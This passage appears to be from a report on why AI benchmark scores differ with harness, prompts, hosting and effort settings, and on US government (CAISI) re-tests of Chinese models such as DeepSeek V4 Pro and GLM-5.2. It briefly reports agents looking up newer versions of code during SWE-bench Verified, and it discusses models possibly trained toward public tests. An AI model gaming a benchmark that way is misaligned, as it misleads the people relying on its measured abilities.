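Most models did better in their developer's harness, but Gemini 3 Pro did much worse. It trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's harness but led it in Terminus 2. The only Chinese entry, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scored 58.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. With only one entry, the results don't show whether GLM-5.1 would do better in another harness.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness also changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists February 2026 results for six models in mini-SWE-agent and two fuller harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands.

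| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | not listed |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than all four Chinese models in SWE-agent but lower than all four in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-Next moves from last place to second, although its score changes by only half a point. A developer could truthfully publish either set of scores, and the choice would give readers a very different impression of how the Chinese models compare with Sonnet.

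Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. Adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark, but a standard harness may suit one model and hold another back.

### Prompts and programming interfaces

The prompt affects scores less than it used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four public testing tools use differently worded prompts and different default temperatures (how randomly a model chooses its words) for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. When Epoch varied both settings for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce that range.

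Older models sometimes showed larger gaps. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed but could not trace the cause, because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature. However, in a comparison of models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' GPQA scores were close to its own and that systematic overstatement was rare.

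The programming interface can matter more than the prompt. Many hosts accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, so testers often use it for every model. MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, differed by 23 points between that format and MiniMax's own interface. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Testers who use one format for every model to be fair may therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

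### Memory, processing power and tokens

A correct solution can fail if it needs more memory or processing power than the agent's container allows. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource limits, and agents scored 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the tightest, according to Learn Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the limits to three times a task's specification mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, the extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

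Z.ai found an effect of similar size when it repaired the containers in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The repairs raised the score of a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 52.4% to 57.9% with no change to the instructions.

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose new resource limits for version 4.0, and gave every task eight hours. The leading models now rarely run out of time, so speed should affect Kimi K3.1 Pro's 67% score less than it affected scores on older versions. But limits on tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, can still cause failures. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs.

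### Reasoning effort

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. The cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points between its lowest and highest settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20.

These ranges are larger than many of the gaps between Chinese and American models, so a comparison that leaves out the effort setting is close to meaningless. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, well behind Opus 5.5 at maximum effort but 11 points ahead of it at low effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both score 32 at maximum effort, 3 points below Opus 5.5 at low effort.

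Models run at the same effort setting may still do different amounts of work. At maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 3 points lower than Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. A buyer with a fixed budget might learn more from comparing models at equal cost than at "max" effort.

### Number of attempts

Testers also decide how often to repeat each task. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified is unreliable. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. Anthropic made between 5 and 15 attempts per task when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

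Running each task several times does not make a close ranking reliable. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on LessWrong, examined the version 2.0 leaderboard, where each agent makes at least five attempts at each task. After accounting for the limited number of tasks, it found that the score difference in 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring entries was small enough to be due to chance.

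### Epoch AI's re-runs of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI holds most of these settings constant when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Its standard harness is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. The model has a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's format and a patching tool in OpenAI's format. It has no access to the network or to the project's later history. In the prompt, Epoch AI tells the model not to change the tests, because without this instruction a sensible reorganisation of the code could fail them.

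The token limit is 2 million tokens of new text, plus 20 million tokens of earlier text that the model rereads. Models rarely reach it unless they get stuck in a loop. The tools are more likely to favor some models over others. Epoch AI chose the two American formats because other developers often adopt them, but a Chinese model may have had less training with them than Claude or GPT.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out would add 3.2 points to the score of a model that solved every other task and none of those 16. The real effect is probably much smaller. GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench team's own leaderboard would change by only 0.1 points. Developers have also left out tasks, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5 on 477.

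In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits and reran the key models. The same models scored significantly higher. An outside tester's lower score can therefore result from a weaker set-up, even when the tester is careful and has no stake in the result.

### Developers' scores and outside scores

The next table compares five developers' scores on SWE-bench Verified with other testers' scores. The developers' figures for MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.2 come from Steel.dev, which tracks published results. The outside scores come from Vals AI, Wizwand's list, the SWE-bench team's re-run that Willison reported, and Chen and colleagues' study of disguised code. From that study, the table uses the result on the original code.

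| Model | Country | Developer's score | Outside score | Outside source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 95.0% | 95.0% | Vals AI | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 80.9% | 77.8% | Wizwand (mini-SWE-agent) | 3.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | 80.2% | 75.8% | SWE-bench team | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 79.0% | 72.8% | Chen and colleagues | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 80.0% | 72.8% | SWE-bench team | 7.2 |

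Differences in test settings could explain all of these gaps. The largest gap is smaller than the 11-point difference that changing the harness made to GPT-5's score. DeepSeek reported its score at the model's maximum effort setting, which Chen and colleagues may not have used. Random variation between single runs could also explain much of the two middle gaps. The gaps for the two Chinese models are within the range of those for the American models, but five models are too few to compare the countries.

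But we would also expect these gaps if a developer tried several harnesses and published only the best result. One way to check a developer's score is to rerun the test in the developer's own harness. CAIS did this for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and reproduced OpenAI's figures in Codex, OpenAI's harness. It got lower figures in a harness with only a command line. OpenAI's score was therefore accurate for Codex but would have overstated how well GPT-5.4 does in the simpler harness.

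### One model on many servers

Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model and sell access to it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. The providers studied differed in speed, how they reported errors and how much text a model could handle at once. The study did not measure whether the answers were equally good.

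Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from about 80% to below 40% across 15 providers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers rejected requests when they received too many, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the advertised limit. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model scored the same at all three levels.

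Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which makes the range look worse than it would in careful testing. In its usual benchmark runs, it makes sure such errors are gone before publishing a score. It also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Early tests of a new open-weight model are therefore especially likely to score it too low.

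Providers may also make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The six that used 8-bit versions scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 than the 13 that used 16-bit versions, and 9 points lower on AIME 2025. AIME is so short that 9 points is less than three questions. The paper gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another, so its exact figures need caution.

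Compression may lower scores less than these results suggest. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collected published tests of compressed models with 9 to 20 billion parameters and found that many of the reported losses were smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise. There is stronger evidence that rejected requests and truncated answers cause low scores.

### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

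Agentic tasks depend on tool calls, the messages a model sends to make the harness run a command or open a file. Each call must follow an exact format, called a schema, or the harness cannot carry it out. After users complained about tool calls in Kimi K2, Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to compare other hosts with its own API. The test sends each host 4,000 requests and checks the replies.

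The simpler check measures the share of tool calls that follow the schema. The table shows some November 2025 results for two versions of Kimi K2. vLLM and SGLang are free programs for running models, and the other entries are companies.

| Host or program | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
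| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host can serve one version of a model well and the next one badly, as DeepInfra did, so testers have to check the host again for each model.

Small error rates can add up over a long task. If 85% of tool calls are valid and a task needs 20 calls, the chance that all of them are valid is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. If 99% of calls are valid, the chance is about 82%. This assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. The real loss is smaller when the harness lets the model try again.

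The other check is whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's copy. Let P be the share of the host's calls that match a call from Moonshot's API, and R the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's copy also makes. The score is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Because the model's output is partly random, Moonshot's API averaged 84% for Kimi K2 0905 when compared with itself. Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. Groq's copy made only valid tool calls but scored 69.5%, so it often called tools at different points from Moonshot's copy. Nebius scored 50.6%.

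Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it gains when customers distrust its competitors. But it published the code and half of the test requests, so anyone can check the results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* also found that Kimi K2's tool calls were "broken" on vLLM's default settings, while Moonshot's API had made more than 1,200 calls without a format error.

Part of the problem is that Moonshot's API corrects the labels on earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. Moonshot also advises hosts to force the model's output to fit the schema. Someone who downloads the weights has to add these steps to get the performance Moonshot reports.

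Moonshot AI released a broader test in 2026, alongside Kimi K2.6. It adds mathematics, image and coding benchmarks, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported to wrong settings, such as temperature. Moonshot also found "widespread" differences between its own API and other hosts.

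These faults mostly lower scores, so a low outside score for an open-weight model is only weak evidence that its developer exaggerated its results. Testers can check their set-up by first reproducing a known result, as NIST did with DeepSeek V4. For users, a developer's published score may instead be too high. Moonshot's scores are for Kimi running on Moonshot's own servers, and a customer of a cheaper host may get a worse model under the same name.

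### What a score must disclose

To repeat a score, a tester needs to know the benchmark's version and any tasks left out, the harness and prompt, the effort setting and temperature, and the limits on time, tokens and memory. They also need to know the number of attempts, how the developer combined the results, and whether the agent could use the internet. For an open-weight model, they need to know who hosted it and whether the host had compressed it.

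The benchmark version matters more now that benchmarks change often. Terminal-Bench uses a three-part version number to show whether old results remain valid. If the first part changes, testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, they need only regrade old runs. A change in the third does not affect scores.

Kimi K3's entry on LHTB, a benchmark of long terminal tasks, is a good example of disclosure. The benchmark's maintainers name the harness, state that the model had one 90-minute attempt at each task, and publish the complete run files. They also explain that the score of 37.8 includes partial credit and that Kimi fully solved only 6 of the 46 tasks (13%). Without that explanation, readers could easily mistake 37.8 for a pass rate.

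Developers are inconsistent about disclosing their test settings. For Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, Anthropic disclosed the harness, the resource limits and the range of attempts per task. DeepSeek tested V3.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual with an "internal code agent framework", according to AI Stats' *SWE-bench Multilingual*, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. Moonshot published recommended settings for testing Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. Practice therefore varies even among Chinese developers, and these examples are too few to show whether they disclose their settings more or less often than American ones.

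## US government re-tests of Chinese models

Since 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models, running every model in the same harness and publishing its settings. This leaves less doubt about how the models were set up. Its tests include a private coding benchmark, PortBench. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. The Department also promotes American AI, so CAISI's work needs checking as closely as a developer's.

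President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

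In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.8% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 63.0% for GPT-5. It solved 40.0% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But it almost matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and beat it by a point on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. Kimi was weakest on agentic tasks, even though those benchmarks were public.

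### Nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of the model on 1 May. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and compared it with three American models. All four ran at their highest reasoning settings.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
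| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
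| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 hacking challenges. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated the full score statistically, so the 32% score is less certain than the other figures. FrontierScience has questions at the level of science olympiads and doctoral research. The three mathematics sets come from American high-school contests and are short. For example, OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so V4 Pro's three-point deficit there equals about one problem.

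Only PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set were held out from the public. CAISI built PortBench, in which an agent must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. Hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the original. The ARC-AGI-2 set contains abstract reasoning puzzles and belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, which calls it "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

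CAISI committed to the whole test suite in advance, so it could not choose tests after seeing which ones V4 Pro failed. It was more selective in its chart comparing DeepSeek's benchmarks with its own, which includes only those CAISI tests on which V4 Pro trailed. The ability score also counts the tests on which the model did well.

### Checking the set-up

CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, which avoids the faults of outside hosts, and used DeepSeek's recommended settings for temperature, system prompt, output length and reasoning. To check for mistakes, it repeated the GPQA-Diamond science test, and the model scored 90%. *Model Drop*, a newsletter article on the release, reports DeepSeek's own figure as 90.1%.

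This is good evidence that the model itself was running properly, but weaker evidence that the agentic tests were run properly. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and needs no tools, so it would not have revealed a fault in how the harness handled V4 Pro's tool calls.

On SWE-bench Verified, where tools matter, V4 Pro scored 74% in CAISI's test and 80.6% in DeepSeek's. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limits. It ran all models in a simple agent loop called ReAct. Each model could use 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges. Rereading earlier parts of the conversation counted for much less toward these limits than writing new text.

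If CAISI's harness also lowered V4 Pro's PortBench score by 6.6 points, the model would score about 51% in a better harness, still 27 points below GPT-5.5's score in CAISI's harness. An unsuitable harness could therefore explain part of the gap, but to explain most of it, the harness would have to lower V4 Pro's score far more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified.

Internet access is another source of uncertainty. In a review of its own test records, NIST found agents looking up newer versions of the code during SWE-bench Verified. CAISI allowed internet access at the time so that agents could install software. The V4 Pro report does not state whether CAISI had since prevented such lookups. If it had not, any of the models' SWE-bench scores could be too high.

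### From nine scores to one

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from the students' answers. CAISI treated the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

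pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ, its chance of solving the task is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and 0% as it falls below. The odds of success, or the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

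CAISI reports ability on a chess-style scale, where every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so the ratio of their odds is

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5, so GPT-5.5 solves it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 58% of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easier task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time. The same gap in ability therefore produces a much smaller difference in scores on easy tasks, which is one reason the models score almost the same on the mathematics contests.

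CAISI gives each score a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between 420 and 500 points, and the ratio is between 10 and 16. These margins don't include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

The 12.5 is the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of solving a single task to V4 Pro's, and does not mean that GPT-5.5 is 12.5 times as good. Ratios calculated from the benchmark averages in the table are smaller. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds are 78 to 22 and V4 Pro's are 44 to 56, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is 5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the difference comes from averaging. If V4 Pro had a 5% chance of solving each task in one third of a benchmark, 50% in another third and 95% in the rest, it would average 50%. A model with 12.5 times the odds on every task would average 77%, and the ratio calculated from the two averages would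 be only 3.4.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every domain. That assumption fits V4 Pro poorly, because the model ties with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but is 39 points behind it on hacking. Its score of 800 is an average over very different results, and a different mix of tests would change it.

### Two months or eight

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. Those models were then about two months old. But on CAISI's suite, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

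DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), said the model's results on reasoning tests suggested it was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of the benchmark table, not DeepSeek's own claim. The company and the agency disagree by two to five months, which is less than the six-month difference between the two-month and eight-month figures. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the lag felt longer than DeepSeek had admitted, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cited estimates of about seven months.

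DeepSeek's table makes V4 Pro look close to the frontier, partly because of which benchmarks it includes. The model scored 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It also had a higher rating than GPT-5.4 on problems from the contest site Codeforces. Problems like these are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning.

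But DeepSeek also published results where V4 Pro trailed other models, which suggests it didn't choose benchmarks only to flatter its model. *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter article on the release, lists several. V4 Pro scored 67.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 75.1% for GPT-5.4, and 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, against 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek's internal tests were also less favourable than its public results. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5 in the company's internal evaluation of agent work. That places it below Opus 4.6, as CAISI's software tests do.

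CAISI's eight-month figure depends heavily on the tests it added. Four benchmarks appear both in the V4 Pro table and in the earlier table CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking results, which includes GPT-5. V4 Pro scores higher than GPT-5 on all four.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.9% | 90% |
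| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |

CAISI may have improved its set-up between the two reports, which would help the later model. Even so, these four results alone would put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5. V4 Pro must have lost that lead on other tests, most likely CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points.

CAISI does not release the PortBench tasks, so DeepSeek could not have included the benchmark in its table, and the omission is not a sign of selective reporting.

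### The fall from public to private coding tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified but only 44% on PortBench, 30 points lower. GPT-5.5's score was just 3 points lower on PortBench, at 78% compared with 81%. This looks like strong evidence that DeepSeek had trained toward the public test and that GPT-5.5's skill was more general.

GPT-5.4 mini is a useful control because it is an American model whose overall ability score of 749 is close to V4 Pro's 800. It scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, a fall of 32 points. If such a fall showed that DeepSeek had tuned its model to SWE-bench, it would also show that OpenAI had done so.

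The other rows support the same conclusion. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 3 points on PortBench, 1 on SWE-bench Verified and 3 on GPQA-Diamond. Its biggest lead is 7 points on OTIS-AIME, or about two problems. If V4 Pro's public scores were unusually inflated, it should beat GPT-5.4 mini on public tests but lose to it on private ones, which did not happen.

A simpler explanation for the falls is that PortBench is harder for models of this level. The agent has to rewrite a whole program and reproduce every behaviour the tests might check, whereas many SWE-bench fixes are a few lines long. The four models are within 8 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 37 points on PortBench, so a small deficit on the first can become a large one on the second even if no model has memorised answers.

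PortBench also gives partial credit. Its score is the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, so V4 Pro's 44% does not mean that it ported 44% of the programs correctly. The difference between this score and a SWE-bench score has no clear meaning. Comparing the models with one another on PortBench is safer, and GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro there is far too large to be chance.

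Results on public benchmarks also support the simpler explanation that the Chinese models do worse on long, difficult tasks, whether or not the tasks are secret. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI lists as public, and the gap was wider than on either held-out test. Kimi K2 Thinking had likewise trailed GPT-5 by a wide margin on public hacking exercises.

GPT-5.4 mini is a limited control because it is a single model and covers only one of the two held-out tests. Technical problems with the run left it without an ARC-AGI-2 score. OpenAI may also have trained it toward SWE-bench-style tasks, and the company's own probes found that another of its models, GPT-5.2, could recall parts of the benchmark. Public scores could overstate the abilities of both GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek's model, so the comparison is evidence only against the claim that DeepSeek's scores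 are inflated more than an American competitor's.

### A tester with an interest

The US government wants American AI companies to beat Chinese ones, and some officials have used CAISI's results to promote those American companies. When CAISI's first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. He also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted.

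A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* read the V4 Pro report in two possible ways: DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, or the US government may have found that American models win on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter said a tester could bias results without fabricating any, by looking harder for bugs when some models fail than when others do. The commenter would not be surprised if a Chinese tester reached the opposite conclusion.

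The worry about uneven bug-hunting is reasonable, because outsiders can't inspect how PortBench grades a model's work. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description, and in July it still listed the benchmark as non-public. A private test must keep its tasks secret, but CAISI could let a trusted outside group run a sample of them, or publish a few retired tasks with each model's output.

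However, the commenter overstated how much of the evidence is secret. The thread lists CTF-Archive-Diamond as private, but CAISI describes it as public. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks belong to a foundation outside the government. Even without PortBench, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 39 on the hacking challenges.

CAISI has also published results favorable to DeepSeek. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks it compared. It published GPT-5.4 mini scores that weaken the case against DeepSeek, which an agency that wanted only to discredit the model could have left out.

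Some American officials benefit from high Chinese scores. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which wanted Congress to act, used NIST's assessment of a Z.ai model to warn that Chinese models were catching up in cybersecurity. Because both high and low scores are politically useful, it is harder to say which way political pressure would push CAISI's numbers, though this doesn't prove that CAISI is neutral.

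Like CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. This is a partial check on CAISI's result, because UK AISI works with CAISI and neither government is neutral about China.

### The choice of domains

CAISI weights its five domains equally, and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. In the V4 Pro table, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench counts for a tenth. These three of the nine benchmarks make up half the total weight, and they are the three on which V4 Pro did worst against GPT-5.5.

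By a rough calculation, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 14 percentage points if each benchmark counts equally, and by 20 if each domain counts equally, as in CAISI's method. These averages are not CAISI's ability score, but the weighting affects both in the same direction.

Weighting domains equally is a sensible default, and it stops three similar mathematics contests from dominating the result. But it also makes hacking a fifth of the total, which makes more sense for a security agency than for most software companies. CAISI's nine benchmarks also leave out writing, factual recall and long documents. Recall tests would probably have lowered V4 Pro's standing, given its SimpleQA score. Long-document tests might have raised it, since DeepSeek reports that the model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of this kind.

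A buyer can avoid the problem by ignoring the combined score and reading only the relevant rows. V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics questions, scoring higher on four of five tests, but it is well behind on long programming tasks.

The lag in months also depends on the weights, and some readers drew a stronger conclusion from it than CAISI had. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that Chinese models were losing ground, and the title of the Hacker News thread made the same claim. CAISI's written findings put the lag at roughly eight months and did not state that it was growing.

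### The cost comparison

In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But its later report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The cost comparison depends on which American model is chosen. CAISI excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. If public benchmarks overstate V4 Pro's ability, this filter could have removed cheaper American models that are just as good in practice. GPT-5.4 mini is still a fair match because it has a similar ability score, but it may not be the cheapest fair match.

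The cost comparison also depends on the task. DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice the $0.75 OpenAI charges for GPT-5.4 mini. For input the server has already processed and stored, DeepSeek charges 1.45 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 7.5 cents. An agent rereads the same material at every step, so DeepSeek's prices favour long tasks, while OpenAI's favour single questions with long inputs.

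CAISI's cost comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out what users pay for failed attempts. CAISI also left out PortBench, its private coding test, because the cost method could not yet handle partial credit.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and said its coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier, in December 2025. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6.

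The table combines the coding results from the two reports. For the models that appear in both, the scores agree to within half a point.

| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 19 |
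| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GLM-5.2 and the American control show nearly the same pattern as V4 Pro. All three score between 73% and 76% on SWE-bench Verified and between 41% and 44% on PortBench. Knowing a model's country of origin would not have helped predict its PortBench score from its SWE-bench score.

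US models can show such a fall too. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but less than a point higher on PortBench. It also beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but lost to it by 17 points on PortBench, which is private. If a Chinese model had produced these results, many readers would have suspected training toward the test. Opus 4.8 may have improved at fixing bugs without improving at rewriting whole programs, but the same could be true of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models.

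GLM-5.2's score falls 7 points more than Opus 4.8's between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, but this difference could easily be chance. CAISI reports standard errors on PortBench of 4.5 points for GLM-5.2 and 4.0 for Opus 4.8. Combined with the smaller errors on SWE-bench Verified, these give the difference a standard error of about 6.5 points.

CAISI tried to give GLM-5.2 a fair test. It used the compressed version of the weights that Z.ai appears to serve, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics exam. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. As with V4 Pro, neither reproduced test uses tools, so the results do not confirm that the agentic harness suited the model.

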